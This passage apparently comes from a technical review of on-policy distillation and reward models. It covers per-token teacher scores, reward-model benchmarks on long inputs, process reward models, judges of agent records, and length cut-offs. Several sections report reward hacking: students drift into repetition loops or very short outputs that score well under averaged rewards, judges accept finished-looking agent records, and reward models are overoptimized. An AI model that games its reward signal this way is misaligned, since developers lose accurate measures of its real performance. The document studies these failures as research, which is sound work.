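These findings conflict less than they seem to, because entropy describes the teacher's whole distribution, while the reward compares two models on a single token. The table gives four invented examples. In the one with a branching factor of 1.06, the teacher puts all its remaining probability on one other token, and in the one with a branching factor of 100, it spreads its probability evenly over 100 tokens.

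| Situation | Student's probability for its token | Teacher's probability for that token | Teacher's branching factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition loop | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.06 | 0 |
| Incoherent text | 0.01 | 0.01 | 100 | 0 |
| Mistake the teacher recognizes | 0.90 | 0.01 | 1.06 | −4.5 |
| Confident student, uncertain teacher | 0.90 | 0.01 | 100 | −4.5 |

Uncertainty and agreement can thus both increase with depth. If half of the late rollouts are loops and half are incoherent, the two models agree in all of them, and the average branching factor is about 50, which describes neither half. This could plausibly reconcile the studies, but none of them measured both quantities separately for each type of failure in late text.

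The teacher's confidence alone is therefore a poor measure of reliability. Trusting confident scores would keep the loops, while discarding uncertain ones would lose useful penalties, because an uncertain teacher can still give nonsense a low score.

Agreement between the two models is just as ambiguous, because training is also supposed to increase it. In Li and colleagues' successful run, the overlap between the two models' 16 most likely tokens rose from about 72% to above 91%. A developer who sees agreement rising needs other evidence, such as a repetition detector or a check of final answers, to tell whether the student is learning or both models are following the same bad text.

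### Average scores and correct answers

A teacher's scores, if informative, should be higher on correct rollouts than on incorrect ones. Li and colleagues tested two teachers that ranked correct rollouts above incorrect ones about equally often (73% and 75% of the time), but JustRL-1.5B improved the student and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B did not.

Late in training, the 7B teacher's scores on the tokens that both models ranked highly were larger than JustRL's, but the gradient in its training run remained much smaller. Li and colleagues suggest that the scores at different positions pushed the weights in different directions and partly canceled out, but they have not tested this.

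The 73% and 75% figures may also overstate how well the teachers judge reasoning. On easy problems, rollouts tend to be correct and the two models tend to agree on the text. If the comparison pools many problems, average reward could separate correct from incorrect rollouts partly by separating easy problems from hard ones. Comparing correct and incorrect rollouts on the same problem would rule this out.

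Wang and colleagues use a similar measure, which they call informativeness:

$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r \mid \text{correct}\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\bar r \mid \text{incorrect}\big],$$

where $\bar r$ is a rollout's average per-token reward. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with four teachers: Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B, and a version of each with further training by GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method. In these runs the software limited extreme rewards.

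| Teacher | Informativeness during training | Student's progress |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B | Near zero | Fast early gains, then a plateau |
| Qwen3-4B-GRPO | Negative throughout | Early drop, little progress afterward |
| Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO | Negative at first, then positive | Late gains and the best final accuracy |

The strongest of the four models, Qwen3-4B-GRPO, was thus the worst teacher. Wang and colleagues conclude that informativeness precisely predicts how well distillation will work. But informativeness was initially negative for both the best and worst teachers, so a developer who measured it only before training could not have told them apart. Its later rise with Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO could also result from the student's improvement, which changes the rollouts that the teacher scores.

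Other results weaken the claim further. Li and colleagues' 7B teacher failed even though it gave higher average scores to correct rollouts, which means its informativeness was positive. In another comparison by Wang and colleagues, which limits extreme rewards, the student scored 13.5% on AIME 2025 with the supposedly misleading Qwen3-4B-GRPO as its teacher and 13.7% with Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO. That is hard to reconcile with the first experiment, in which the student of Qwen3-4B-GRPO stayed near 2% on the same test. Informativeness may help explain some failures, but four runs are too few to establish it as a predictor.

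### Scores on the final answer

An average over a whole rollout can hide what happens at individual tokens. In *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked only at the tokens of the final answer, where a checker can determine the correct sign of the score. They call a score noisy if it is negative on a correct answer or positive on an incorrect one. Qwen3-1.7B wrote one correct and one incorrect rollout for each of 500 math problems, and three larger Qwen3 models scored them.

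| Teacher | Correct answers with negative scores | Incorrect answers with positive scores | Overall noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 20.4% | 40.8% | 30.6% |
| 30 billion | – | – | 34.7% |
| 235 billion | 97.8% | 3.4% | 50.6% |

The largest teacher penalized nearly every answer, right or wrong. Half of the answers were correct, so a teacher that penalized every answer would have a noise rate of 50%. Ding and Zhang attribute the increase to a growing mismatch between the student's text and what the larger teachers would write.

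Judging a score by its sign is strict, though. If the student gives a correct answer a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.98, the reward is about −0.01, which counts as noise but has almost no effect on training. A teacher that penalizes everything can also be informative if it penalizes wrong answers more, and noise rates do not measure that difference.

Positive scores on wrong answers are less surprising. The teacher may already have penalized the step where the reasoning went wrong, as in the ice-cube example from Thinking Machines Lab, so a noisy score at the end does not make the whole rollout useless.

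Ding and Zhang's training results are consistent with this. A student trained only on rollouts with noisy answer scores improved about as much as one trained only on the other rollouts or one trained on all of them. They conclude that training is surprisingly insensitive to noise. Another possibility is that the scores on a few answer tokens are a poor guide to the quality of the hundreds or thousands of scores before them. The test also did not compare scores at different positions, so it provides no evidence that scores get worse later in an output.

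### Whether the update points toward success

*Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a paper from Apple, compares the teacher's update with an ideal one. The ideal update at a prefix is the weight change that most increases the student's probability of reaching a correct answer. The researchers estimate it by generating further rollouts from selected points. Their gradient alignment score is the cosine similarity between the two updates, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

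The mathematics is easiest to see for the logits at a single prefix $h$. Suppose later choices follow the student's current policy. The ideal change to the logit of token $v$ is then proportional to

$$\pi_\theta(v \mid h)\,\big[\Lambda_S(h,v) - \Lambda_S(h)\big],$$

where $\Lambda_S(h,v)$ is the student's recoverability after it adds $v$. Full-vocabulary distillation changes the same logit in proportion to

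$$\pi_\theta(v \mid h)\,\big[\rho(v) - \bar\rho\big],$$

where $\rho(v)$ is the reward for $v$ and $\bar\rho$ its average under the student. The teacher's scores therefore help when the tokens with above-average rewards are also the ones that raise the student's chance of success. Their absolute level does not matter, which is another reason not to rely on signs alone.

Across several self-distillation setups and outside teachers, alignment was substantially higher on incorrect rollouts than on correct ones, even though the teacher in the handover tests continued well from correct rollouts and poorly from incorrect ones. The two results are compatible. If a student would succeed 95% of the time whichever reasonable token it chose, the ideal update would be close to zero, and the teacher's preferences among those tokens would mostly reflect style. On an incorrect rollout, some choices affect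 success much more, and the teacher may identify some of them even if it could not finish the solution itself.

The result is therefore evidence that low recoverability does not justify discarding all incorrect rollouts. Scores deep in an incorrect rollout may still be poor, because the most useful ones could come just before or just after the first mistake. Comparing alignment by depth, separately for correct and incorrect rollouts, would measure the decline more directly than entropy does.

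### How totals and averages favor the wrong length

To compare whole rollouts, researchers have to sum or average the token scores, and either method can favor a bad answer because of its length. In this invented example, the third rollout contains 1,000 tokens of wrong reasoning with an average score of −0.1, followed by 9,000 repeated tokens that score zero.

| Rollout | Tokens | Sum of scores | Average score |
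|---|---|---|---|
| Correct solution | 2,000 | −40 | −0.02 |
| Wrong one-line answer | 20 | −2 | −0.10 |
| Wrong solution followed by a loop | 10,000 | −100 | −0.01 |

The sum ranks the one-line answer first because expected rewards are never positive and a longer text has more chances to lose points. The average ranks the wrong solution with the loop first because the repeated tokens lower its average penalty.

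Wang and colleagues express this dilution in a formula. If the reasoning ends at token $T_0$ with a total score of $A_{\text{core}}$, and filler continues until token $T$, the average is

$$\bar r = \frac{A_{\text{core}}}{T} + \frac{T-T_0}{T}\,\bar r_{\text{filler}}.$$

As the filler gets longer, the average score approaches the filler's own average, $\bar r_{\text{filler}}$. Wang and colleagues give the limit as zero, which is right only if $\bar r_{\text{filler}}$ is zero. A repetition loop on which both models agree has an average score very close to zero.

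The average can also reward stopping early. An opening such as "We are given the problem" receives little penalty because the teacher would be likely to write it too, while the reasoning that follows may be penalized. An output that ends after the opening keeps the good score without solving the problem.

Both patterns appeared in Wang and colleagues' training runs. With Qwen3-4B-GRPO as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B as the student, responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed as the length limit cut off the final answers, but the average score kept rising. With Qwen3-1.7B-GRPO as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, outputs late in training were extremely short but still scored well.

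Wang and colleagues say the student learned to exploit the average, but the formula does not quite explain how. In the usual token-level update, the token that starts a loop receives only its own score and gets no credit for improving the average. Length can still weaken the correction, because some implementations, including Ding and Zhang's, divide each rollout's update by its number of tokens. Adding 9,000 tokens after 1,000 wrong ones then cuts the penalties on the wrong tokens to a tenth, but it does not reward the added tokens.

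A more convincing explanation is that the teacher penalizes some bad behavior less than the alternatives. Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, point out that when most rewards are negative, training mainly lowers token probabilities by different amounts. Because probabilities must add up to 1, whatever the teacher penalizes least can gain probability. A loop could therefore become more common without ever earning a positive reward.

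Cui and colleagues ranked the untrained student's responses by average reward and divided them into ten equal groups. With JustRL-1.5B as the teacher and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the student, the higher-scoring groups contained more correct answers, and their responses were shorter and closer to the teacher's usual length. With Qwen3-4B as the teacher and Qwen3-1.7B-Base as the student, the higher-scoring groups contained longer and more repetitive responses. The untrained base model solved almost no problems, so this second ranking provides little evidence about correctness, but it does show that long, repetitive responses received higher rewards even before training began.

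Training then made this text much more common. The figures below come from the Qwen3-4B run, which was tested on three years of AIME problems with a limit of about 8,000 tokens.

| Model | Accuracy | Responses cut off at the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 19.6% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Student before training | 0.2% | 4.1% | 4.2% |
| Student after training | 5.4% | 99.4% | 38.0% |

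The teacher almost never wrote such text, so a developer could not have predicted the problem by reading its answers. The training curves would not have helped either, because the loss and the average reward converged as smoothly as in the successful JustRL run. A developer who ranked a sample of the student's rollouts by the teacher's scores and read the top ones would have discovered the teacher's preference before the first update.

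## Benchmarks of reward models on long material

A teacher in distillation only predicts text, so it can continue a mistake that it would identify if prompted to check. A reward model is trained to judge text, which might make it more reliable on long material. Benchmarks can test this fairly directly by comparing its judgments with known answers. But a reward model that handles a long document well may not handle a long answer or a long record of an agent's actions.

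### Longer inputs

*LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduced Long-RewardBench, a benchmark with inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Each item contains a question, a long context such as a document, and candidate answers. The reward model must pick the better of two answers or rank up to four.

A first experiment tested four generative reward models on picking the better of two answers. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-8B are general models, while Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B and Selene-1-Mini-Llama-3.1-8B had extra training as judges. The test used questions about a single document and synthetic reasoning problems, with 150 items in each of seven length intervals. Below 1,000 tokens, most of the models did well, and the Skywork model was almost always right about documents. At 4,000 tokens, all four fell below 50%, the score expected from guessing, and none recovered consistently at greater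 lengths. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0% on the reasoning problems at 128,000 tokens.

A model that guessed would not score 0%. Tang and colleagues found that on long inputs the models often ignored the required answer format or gave an explanation that contradicted their verdict. If the benchmark counts an unusable answer as wrong, then

$$\text{accuracy} = v \times a,$$

where $v$ is the share of usable answers and $a$ is the accuracy among them. A score of 25% could come from a model that guesses and gives a usable answer half the time. It could also come from a model that is right three times in four but gives a usable answer only a third of the time.

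In the benchmark's full results, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B scored between 49% and 60% when choosing the better of two answers, but 0% when ranking two answers. Both tasks require the same judgment, so the difference probably comes from the answer format. Two other models scored 0% at 16,000 tokens and above, most likely because their context windows hold only about 8,000 tokens.

The full results also don't show a general decline with length. These are accuracies on choosing between two answers:

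| Reward model | 4K tokens | 16K | 64K | 128K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.9% | 44.5% | 45.7% | 36.5% |
| Selene-1-Mini (8B) | 58.0% | 51.0% | 59.0% | 57.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 61.4% | 59.6% | 69.8% | 80.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.9% | 57.5% | 64.7% | 80.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.9% | 34.9% | 44.8% | 25.2% |
| Qwen3-8B after retraining | 60.3% | 55.5% | 64.7% | 87.0% |

Two of the models did best on the longest inputs, but the mix of tasks also changes with length, so this doesn't show that length helped them. Summaries and safety cases make up most of the benchmark's 4,000-token items, while questions about single documents and code make up most of the 128,000-token ones.

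The retraining in the last row has two stages. In the first, a strong model judges the answers using only the relevant passages, which is easier. The researchers then pad those passages with irrelevant text and train the reward model to give the same verdict on the long version. In the second stage, they train it to prefer verdicts that agree with their explanations. The retraining took at most 36 hours on eight GPUs and raised Qwen3-8B's average over all the benchmark's tasks from 31.3 to 43.9, above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 40.9. It lowered Qwen3-8B's score on a benchmark of short material by about three points.

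Training more than tripled Qwen3-8B's accuracy at 128,000 tokens, but raised it only from 48.2% to 51.8% at 8,000. Modest training could therefore fix much of the original weakness at extreme lengths, and some of that weakness was probably just formatting errors. Classifiers, which are reward models that output a number instead of text, gained only about two points from the same data. They started from higher accuracy and cannot get the format wrong.

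Long-RewardBench mainly lengthens the context before the answers, not the answers, so it is a better guide to how well a reward model judges a short report on a long document than to how well it judges a 30,000-token rollout.

### Longer answers

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, varied the length of the judged answer. They had Gemini 2.5 answer 100 requests at eight lengths, from 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. They then made two copies of each answer, inserting a false or harmful statement in one and a correct or harmless statement at the same place in the other. They did this at one position for every 1,000 tokens, which gives $100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 8) \times 2 = 7{,}200$ pairs over the two kinds of error.

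GPT-4o, a generative model from 2024, generally became less accurate as answers grew longer, and it was worse at finding errors in the middle of an answer than near the beginning or end. The classifier Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 lost much less accuracy as length increased, but it did best when the error came late.

This is better evidence on length than the handover tests, because the planted statement did not cause errors in the rest of the answer, so accumulated errors cannot explain GPT-4o's decline. One bad sentence may be harder to find in 8,000 tokens than in 1,000. But the classifier's results suggest that the decline isn't inevitable, at least for errors a reader can recognize without following a long argument. Two models are too few to tell whether the difference holds for classifiers and generative models in general.

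The classifier is more likely to miss early errors than late ones, which could matter a lot in training because an early mistake can ruin everything after it. Huang and colleagues suggest that the classifier learned to focus on the later part of its input because the two texts in a training pair usually differ there.

Classifiers were also weaker than generative models at judging mathematical reasoning. In the main part of the benchmark, most classifiers chose the correct solution over an incorrect one about 70% of the time, compared with 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Huang and colleagues attribute the gap to the generative models' ability to reason before giving a verdict.

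Generative models instead had trouble scoring answers one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 73.6% overall when it compared answers side by side, but only 40.8% when it scored each answer separately, because it often gave good and bad answers the same score and the benchmark counts ties as mistakes. A training run that scores each rollout separately would get no signal from such ties. Formatting was also a problem, and Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B gave unusable answers 69% of the time when it had to choose the best of four.

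Huang and colleagues tested whether reward models need long training examples by dividing 30,000 preference pairs into four groups by length and training models on each group separately. The classifiers performed about equally well whichever group they trained on. The generative models tended to do better after training on longer texts.

*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) tests judges on naturally varying answers, sorts the items in each of six datasets into four groups by length, and finds that the relationship between length and judge performance depends on the dataset. In one dataset, all four judges did better on the second-shortest group than on the shortest or longest, and in some cases judges did better on longer outputs. Long and short answers in these datasets may also differ in subject and difficulty, so this comparison is less controlled than the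 one with planted errors.

### What counts as wrong after the first mistake

A process reward model scores every step, so it could in principle catch an early mistake before thousands of tokens build on it. But people first have to decide how to label the steps that follow the mistake. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Weakest Link Tells It All* that the correctness of these later steps is ill-defined because they inherit the error.

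Suppose a model has to compute $(6 \times 7 + 10) \times 2$, makes a mistake in the addition, and corrects it at the end. The table compares three ways to label its steps, with invented probabilities in the last column.

| Step | Does this step follow from the one before? | Has there been an error so far? | Chance of a correct final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 × 7 = 42 | Yes | No | 0.95 |
| 42 + 10 = 53 | No | Yes | 0.30 |
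| 53 × 2 = 106 | Yes | Yes | 0.20 |
| "42 + 10 is 52, so the answer is 104" | Yes | Yes | 1.00 |

The labels in the last column indicate recoverability. Jia and colleagues object that these labels make it unclear where the error is, because they depend on what a model writes after each step. The researchers label prefixes instead, as in the third column. Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, and the scorer's task is to find the first prefix with an error.

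Under this rule, later prefixes are more likely to be labeled wrong. If 5% of steps introduce an error, then 5% of prefixes are wrong after one step and 64% after twenty. A scorer could therefore look fairly accurate just by raising its error estimate as the text goes on. In one preliminary run, Jia and colleagues trained a scorer using only whether the final answer was right, and used its highest error probability at any step as its prediction for the whole solution. The scorer learned to judge outcomes instead of individual steps. On wrong solutions, its error estimate was almost zero at the early steps and rose sharply at the last step.

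The rule also mishandles repairs, because it labels the last row of the table as wrong even though the model has fixed its mistake. Jia and colleagues propose removing retracted steps before scoring, so that the scorer evaluates only the reasoning still in use. They did not test this proposal, which matters most for long reasoning, where models often revise earlier steps.

Even a good step scorer's errors add up over a long solution. If it wrongly marks 1% of correct steps as errors, and these mistakes are independent, a correct solution with 100 steps has only a 37% chance of having no step marked wrong. Multiplying the step scores, as Jia and colleagues do to rank whole solutions, also penalizes long solutions. A correct solution with 50 steps that each score 0.99 gets 0.61, which is lower than the 0.66 for a wrong solution with five steps that each score 0.92.

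In practice, missed errors were the bigger problem for their 7-billion-parameter scorer. On the grade-school problems in ProcessBench, where people have marked the first error in each wrong solution, it accepted 92% of the correct solutions and found the exact first error in 51% of the wrong ones. On the olympiad-level problems from Omni-MATH, it still accepted 85% of correct solutions but found the first error in only 11% of wrong ones. The Omni-MATH solutions are probably longer, but the problems are also much harder, so the drop doesn't isolate the effect of length.

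*Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) found that PQM, a process reward model that learns to rank steps against each other, can give high scores even after a fatal error. The evidence is a case study of two solutions, so it shows that this can happen, but not how often.

They propose a scorer that estimates $h_k$, the probability that step $k$ makes a correct answer unreachable, given that no earlier step did. The chance that the solution is still sound after $t$ steps is then

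$$S_t = \prod_{k=1}^{t}(1-h_k).$$

In the case study, this score dropped at the first error and stayed low. It would stay low after any drop, because every factor is at most 1 and so $S_t$ can never rise. If the scorer wrongly treats a repairable mistake as fatal, no later correction can restore the score.

### Long reasoning traces

Reasoning models usually write a long, loosely organized trace before a short final response, but most process reward models were trained only on responses. In *ReasonFlux-PRM*, Zou, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested whether these reward models can pick out good traces. They used four of them to rank 59,000 traces with their responses, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on each reward model's top 1,000, and measured the resulting performance. The table includes the weakest and the strongest of the four.

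| Who or what chose the examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 16.7% | 20.0% | 68.4% |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | 13.3% | 6.7% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the traces | 33.3% | 26.7% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring only the responses | 36.7% | 26.7% | 77.8% |
| People | 33.3% | 33.3% | 78.8% |

The weaker scorer did worse than random choice. The stronger one did much better than random, and slightly better still when it ignored the traces, though the difference on AIME 2024 is a single problem out of 30. Zou and colleagues attribute these results to the form of the traces, which branch and backtrack and are less coherent than responses. Traces are also longer, and the researchers averaged the step scores, which can dilute the effect of a serious mistake. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

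The reward model ReasonFlux-PRM was trained on 10,000 reasoning traces and their final responses. Its developers report that the 7-billion-parameter version improved average accuracy by 12.1% when it selected fine-tuning data, 4.5% in reinforcement learning and 6.3% when it chose among several answers. Like the retraining in *LongRM*, these gains suggest that unfamiliar material is a large part of the problem. However, part of the model's training signal rewards steps that resemble the final response, so a trace that leads smoothly to a wrong response could score well on that part.

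### Records of an agent's actions

An agent's record can contain hundreds of steps, and a correct final state doesn't prove that the steps were acceptable. In *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, a judge decides which subgoal each step serves, whether that subgoal is feasible at that point, and whether the step makes progress. The judge reads the entire record in one request.

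Judges can easily mistake a finished-looking record for a successful one. In a control experiment in *AgentHorizon* (October 2026), Qwen 3.6 27B judged complete records without seeing the user's instruction. The instruction had matched the work in some of the original pairs and had been swapped in others. The model had no way to tell the two groups apart, and it called 98.9% of both successful. Tools for examining the evidence helped some judges but not others.

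A judge's reliability may depend more on what it examines than on how much material there is. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) planted faults in the records of a simulated support desk, including some that left the final reply unchanged. A 14-billion-parameter judge shown only the request and final reply flagged 34% to 76% of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the clean versions equally often because its input was identical. When told to check each step, the same model caught all of these faults and flagged none of 100 clean runs.

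Both tests use pairs of nearly equal length, so they can reveal a judge's blind spots but not whether its reliability declines with length. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes a more direct test, which adds useless steps to a record and counts how often the judge prefers the padded version. An agent trained with a judge that prefers padding would learn to take more steps.

### Overoptimization and total KL

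Benchmarks test reward models on fixed text, whereas training pushes a language model toward text that the reward model scores highly, including text that it overrates. Gao, Schulman and Hilton studied this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimized a language model against the smaller ones. The smaller models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose at first and then fell.

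For reinforcement learning, they fitted the large model's score with

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)},$$

where $\pi$ is the trained model, $\pi_0$ is the model before this training, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants. The KL here covers whole outputs, so it adds up over positions, as in the distillation objective.

If the average KL per token is a constant $\kappa$, the total for an output of $T$ tokens is $\kappa T$. With $\kappa = 0.01$, the total is 5 for 500 tokens and 100 for 10,000, even though the model has changed by the same small amount per token on average.

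Suppose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$ at every length. The true score would then be 1.5 at 500 tokens, peak at 1.8 near 2,000, and fall to 0.8 at 10,000, so a change that is safe for short answers could be far past the peak for long ones. But Gao and colleagues did not fit their curve across output lengths, and the constants may well change with length. Total KL also counts harmless changes of wording, so a model could have a high total without exploiting the reward model.

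Later results from Zhang, Shan and colleagues confirm that optimization pressure can reduce accuracy even when outputs don't get longer. They used reward models to choose the best of several answers to MATH-500 problems, with the same length limit throughout. One version of their reward model, trained without labels for the first error, reached 47.0% accuracy when choosing from 8 answers but only 38.2% when choosing from 128. The larger set contained a correct answer more often, but it also contained more wrong answers that the model scored too highly. With the labels, accuracy rose from 53.0% to 56.6% over the same increase in answers.

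Zhang, Shan and colleagues found overoptimization in their reinforcement-learning runs with PQM and with an ordinary process reward model. The reward climbed quickly while accuracy fell and the outputs became very long and repetitive. The KL penalty was averaged over tokens, so it limited the change per token but not the total change. They report that training with their own scorer avoided this collapse and produced 77.8% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 72.0% for PQM and 76.2% for a checker of final answers. The 43.3% result on AIME 2024 is less certain, because adding the checker's reward lowered it to 33.3%, a difference of three problems.

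The way the software combined the step scores may explain some of the repetition. It credited each token with all later rewards, so if every step earns a positive score, a longer output earns more. Taking the logarithm of scores between 0 and 1 makes them negative, so each extra step lowers the total. When the researchers did this with the two failing reward models, the outputs became too short instead. But the sign of the scores can't be the whole explanation, because the researchers' own scorer also uses logarithms and stayed stable, while a version of it with positive scores produced outputs that were too short.

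## Training experiments: supervising only part of the output

Developers need to know whether a scorer's scores make the student better. Training experiments test this, while benchmarks and handover tests only show how the scorer handles existing text. On-policy distillation suits these experiments because it needs no final answer, so a developer can stop a rollout at any point, or score only some of its tokens, and still train on the result.

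### Length limits and late collapse

Li and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 200 steps under each of six limits on rollout length, with JustRL-1.5B as the teacher. Limits of 3,000 and 7,000 tokens gave the best results. The student learned slowly with limits of 500 or 1,000 tokens because each rollout had few tokens to score. With limits of 10,000 or 15,000, accuracy leveled off or fell, and training became unstable late in the run. The student's and teacher's most likely tokens suddenly overlapped much less, and the student's entropy and update size jumped.

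In the 15,000-token run, entropy first rose at the end of the rollouts, and the rise then spread toward the beginning. It probably spread because the student uses the same weights at every position, so even in token-level training, an update based on the end of a rollout can change how the student writes the beginning.

A long limit does not always cause a collapse. Zhang, Chai and colleagues used the same student, teacher, problem set, learning rate and batch size with a limit of 15,360 tokens, and trained for more than twice as many steps. Over the last ten evaluations, the student averaged 49.3% on AIME 2024, within about two points of their runs with shorter limits.

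Liu and colleagues tested even longer rollouts with the same student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher, Skywork-OR1-Math-7B. They say accuracy rose as rollout length increased from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens, leveled off around 16,000 and declined significantly at 39,000.

| Limit on rollout length | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 tokens | 42.9% | 33.3% | 32.9% | 36.4% |
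| 9,000 | 45.8% | 33.8% | 32.1% | 37.2% |
| 16,000 | 44.2% | 33.8% | 34.2% | 37.4% |
| 39,000 | 43.3% | 32.1% | 30.0% | 35.1% |

The differences are small, and accuracy on AIME 2026 did not rise from 3,000 to 9,000 tokens. Each score comes from 30 problems with eight attempts each, so the drop on AIME 2024 from 45.8% to 43.3% is six attempts out of 240. The decline from the 16,000-token run to the 39,000-token run is more believable because it appears on all three tests, but it is only 16 attempts out of 720.

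The best limit also depends on how similar the student and teacher are. In *When Do We Need On-Policy Distillation?*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) measured similarity before training as the overlap between each model's 64 most probable tokens, averaged over the student's rollouts. Raising the length limit hurt a pair with low overlap and helped a pair with higher overlap. In another comparison, a Qwen3-4B student and its 30-billion-parameter teacher had an overlap of 62.5%. The student averaged 52.5% on four mathematics competitions after training with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, and 44.9% with a limit of about 16,000. For a pair of Nvidia models with 89.3% overlap, the average was 74.8% with the shorter limit and 74.1% with the longer one.

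These results are hard to reconcile with a fixed depth at which a teacher's scores stop being useful. They fit better with the navigation experiment by Zhang, Chai and colleagues, in which the same number of steps caused failures only when student and teacher differed greatly. Length sweeps are also confounded, because raising the length limit adds tokens only to the longest rollouts, which probably contain more failed attempts and loops.

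### Early tokens against late tokens

*On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* makes a cleaner comparison by keeping the rollouts the same and varying which tokens are used for training. A Qwen3-0.6B student wrote full rollouts and was trained on either the first or the last 30% of the tokens in each. Training on the first 30% matched or beat training on every token, while training on the last 30% taught the student very little. Both runs used the same number of supervised tokens, so the amount of supervision cannot explain the gap.

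Zhang, Chai and colleagues divided rollouts more finely and trained a student on a single 10% segment at a time. Segments from the beginning and middle worked well, but later ones worked progressively worse, and some left the student worse than before training. This is some of the best evidence that training on late tokens can do harm, because if the late scores were merely uninformative, accuracy would probably have stayed about the same.

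The harm doesn't prove that the scores were wrong, though. The end of a rollout is mostly checking, concluding and sometimes repeating. A student trained only on this text could become worse at starting a solution even if every score were correct, because the same weights produce both parts. Neither experiment separated correct rollouts from incorrect ones. In the handover tests, the teacher's accuracy fell over the course of incorrect rollouts but not correct ones, so late segments of correct rollouts might have been more useful for training.

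The size of the disagreement between the student and teacher models does not explain the advantage of early tokens either. Zhang, Chai and colleagues found that the KL divergence between the two grew as the output got longer, while Zhou and colleagues, who used a different pair of models, found it highest near the start. Early tokens were more useful in both studies.

Zhou and colleagues also tried choosing 100 tokens from anywhere in each rollout. They used the same pair of Qwen models as in their handover test, again on MATH-500.

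| Tokens used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (untrained student) | 50.95% |
| 100 with the highest reverse KL | 53.35% |
| 100 with the highest student entropy | 62.70% |
| 100 with the highest teacher entropy | 63.30% |
| All tokens | 62.35% |
| First 100 | 65.85% |

The 100 tokens with the highest reverse KL accounted for about 93% of the total loss, yet training on them barely helped. A large loss on a token is therefore a poor sign that training on it will improve the model.

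### Fixed cut-offs

If early tokens are the most useful for training, the student does not need to generate the rest. Zhou and colleagues stopped every rollout after 100 tokens, which cut the time for a training step from 194 seconds to 8, mostly because generation took 5 seconds instead of 180. The exact cut-off mattered little for the Qwen pair in the table, where stopping after 50, 100, 150 or 200 tokens always beat full rollouts. With a Gemma student and a Qwen teacher, which come from different companies, training was stable with 50 tokens but not with 100.

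Those experiments used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. In some of them, the cut-off mainly prevented damage. When Qwen3-1.7B learned from Qwen3-4B, full rollouts lowered its accuracy from 69.20% to 65.85%, while the cut-off left it at 69.20%. When Qwen2.5-14B learned from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, training on full rollouts collapsed, and its best checkpoint scored 5.40%. The cut-off raised the student from 73.80% to 75.15%. The 70-point gap between those two runs is weak evidence of how much the student learns from the first 100 tokens, because the full-rollout run collapsed.

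An early cut-off also leaves nearly all end markers out of training. Zhang, Liao and colleagues had found that a mismatch over end markers can make a student's answers grow until they repeat themselves. Zhou and colleagues found a similar lengthening after training on full rollouts. Their Qwen student averaged about 990 tokens before training, 1,480 after training on full rollouts, and 460 after training on the first 100 tokens. Its teacher averaged 1,210. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether end markers caused the lengthening. If end markers were the cause, the cut-off helped by removing a few harmful tokens, and its success is not evidence about late scores in general.

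Zhang, Chai and colleagues tested longer cut-offs on harder problems. They trained two 1.5-billion-parameter students, one from DeepSeek's R1-Distill series and one called OpenMath, each with its own teacher. Accuracy in the table is averaged over the mathematics competitions AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023.

| Limit on rollout length | R1-Distill accuracy | Hours | OpenMath accuracy | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
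| 15,360 tokens (full) | 54.8% | 29.7 | 73.0% | 39.6 |
| 7,680 (first half) | 55.1% | 18.1 | 73.7% | 20.0 |
| 3,840 (first quarter) | 55.0% | 10.2 | 73.9% | 10.4 |
| 1,536 (first tenth) | 53.3% | 5.3 | 74.1% | 5.2 |
| Growing by 9 tokens per step | 55.1% | 10.1 | 73.5% | 10.0 |

Supervising only the first quarter of the length limit matched full training in about a third of the time for one student and a quarter of the time for the other. The fraction is of the limit, not of each rollout, so a 3,000-token answer is still supervised in full. The differences in accuracy between this setting and full training are too small to show that late tokens did harm. Supervising only the first tenth was too little for the R1-Distill student, which scored about four points lower than with full training on AMC 2023, though slightly higher on AIME 2024.

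### Growing and adaptive cut-offs

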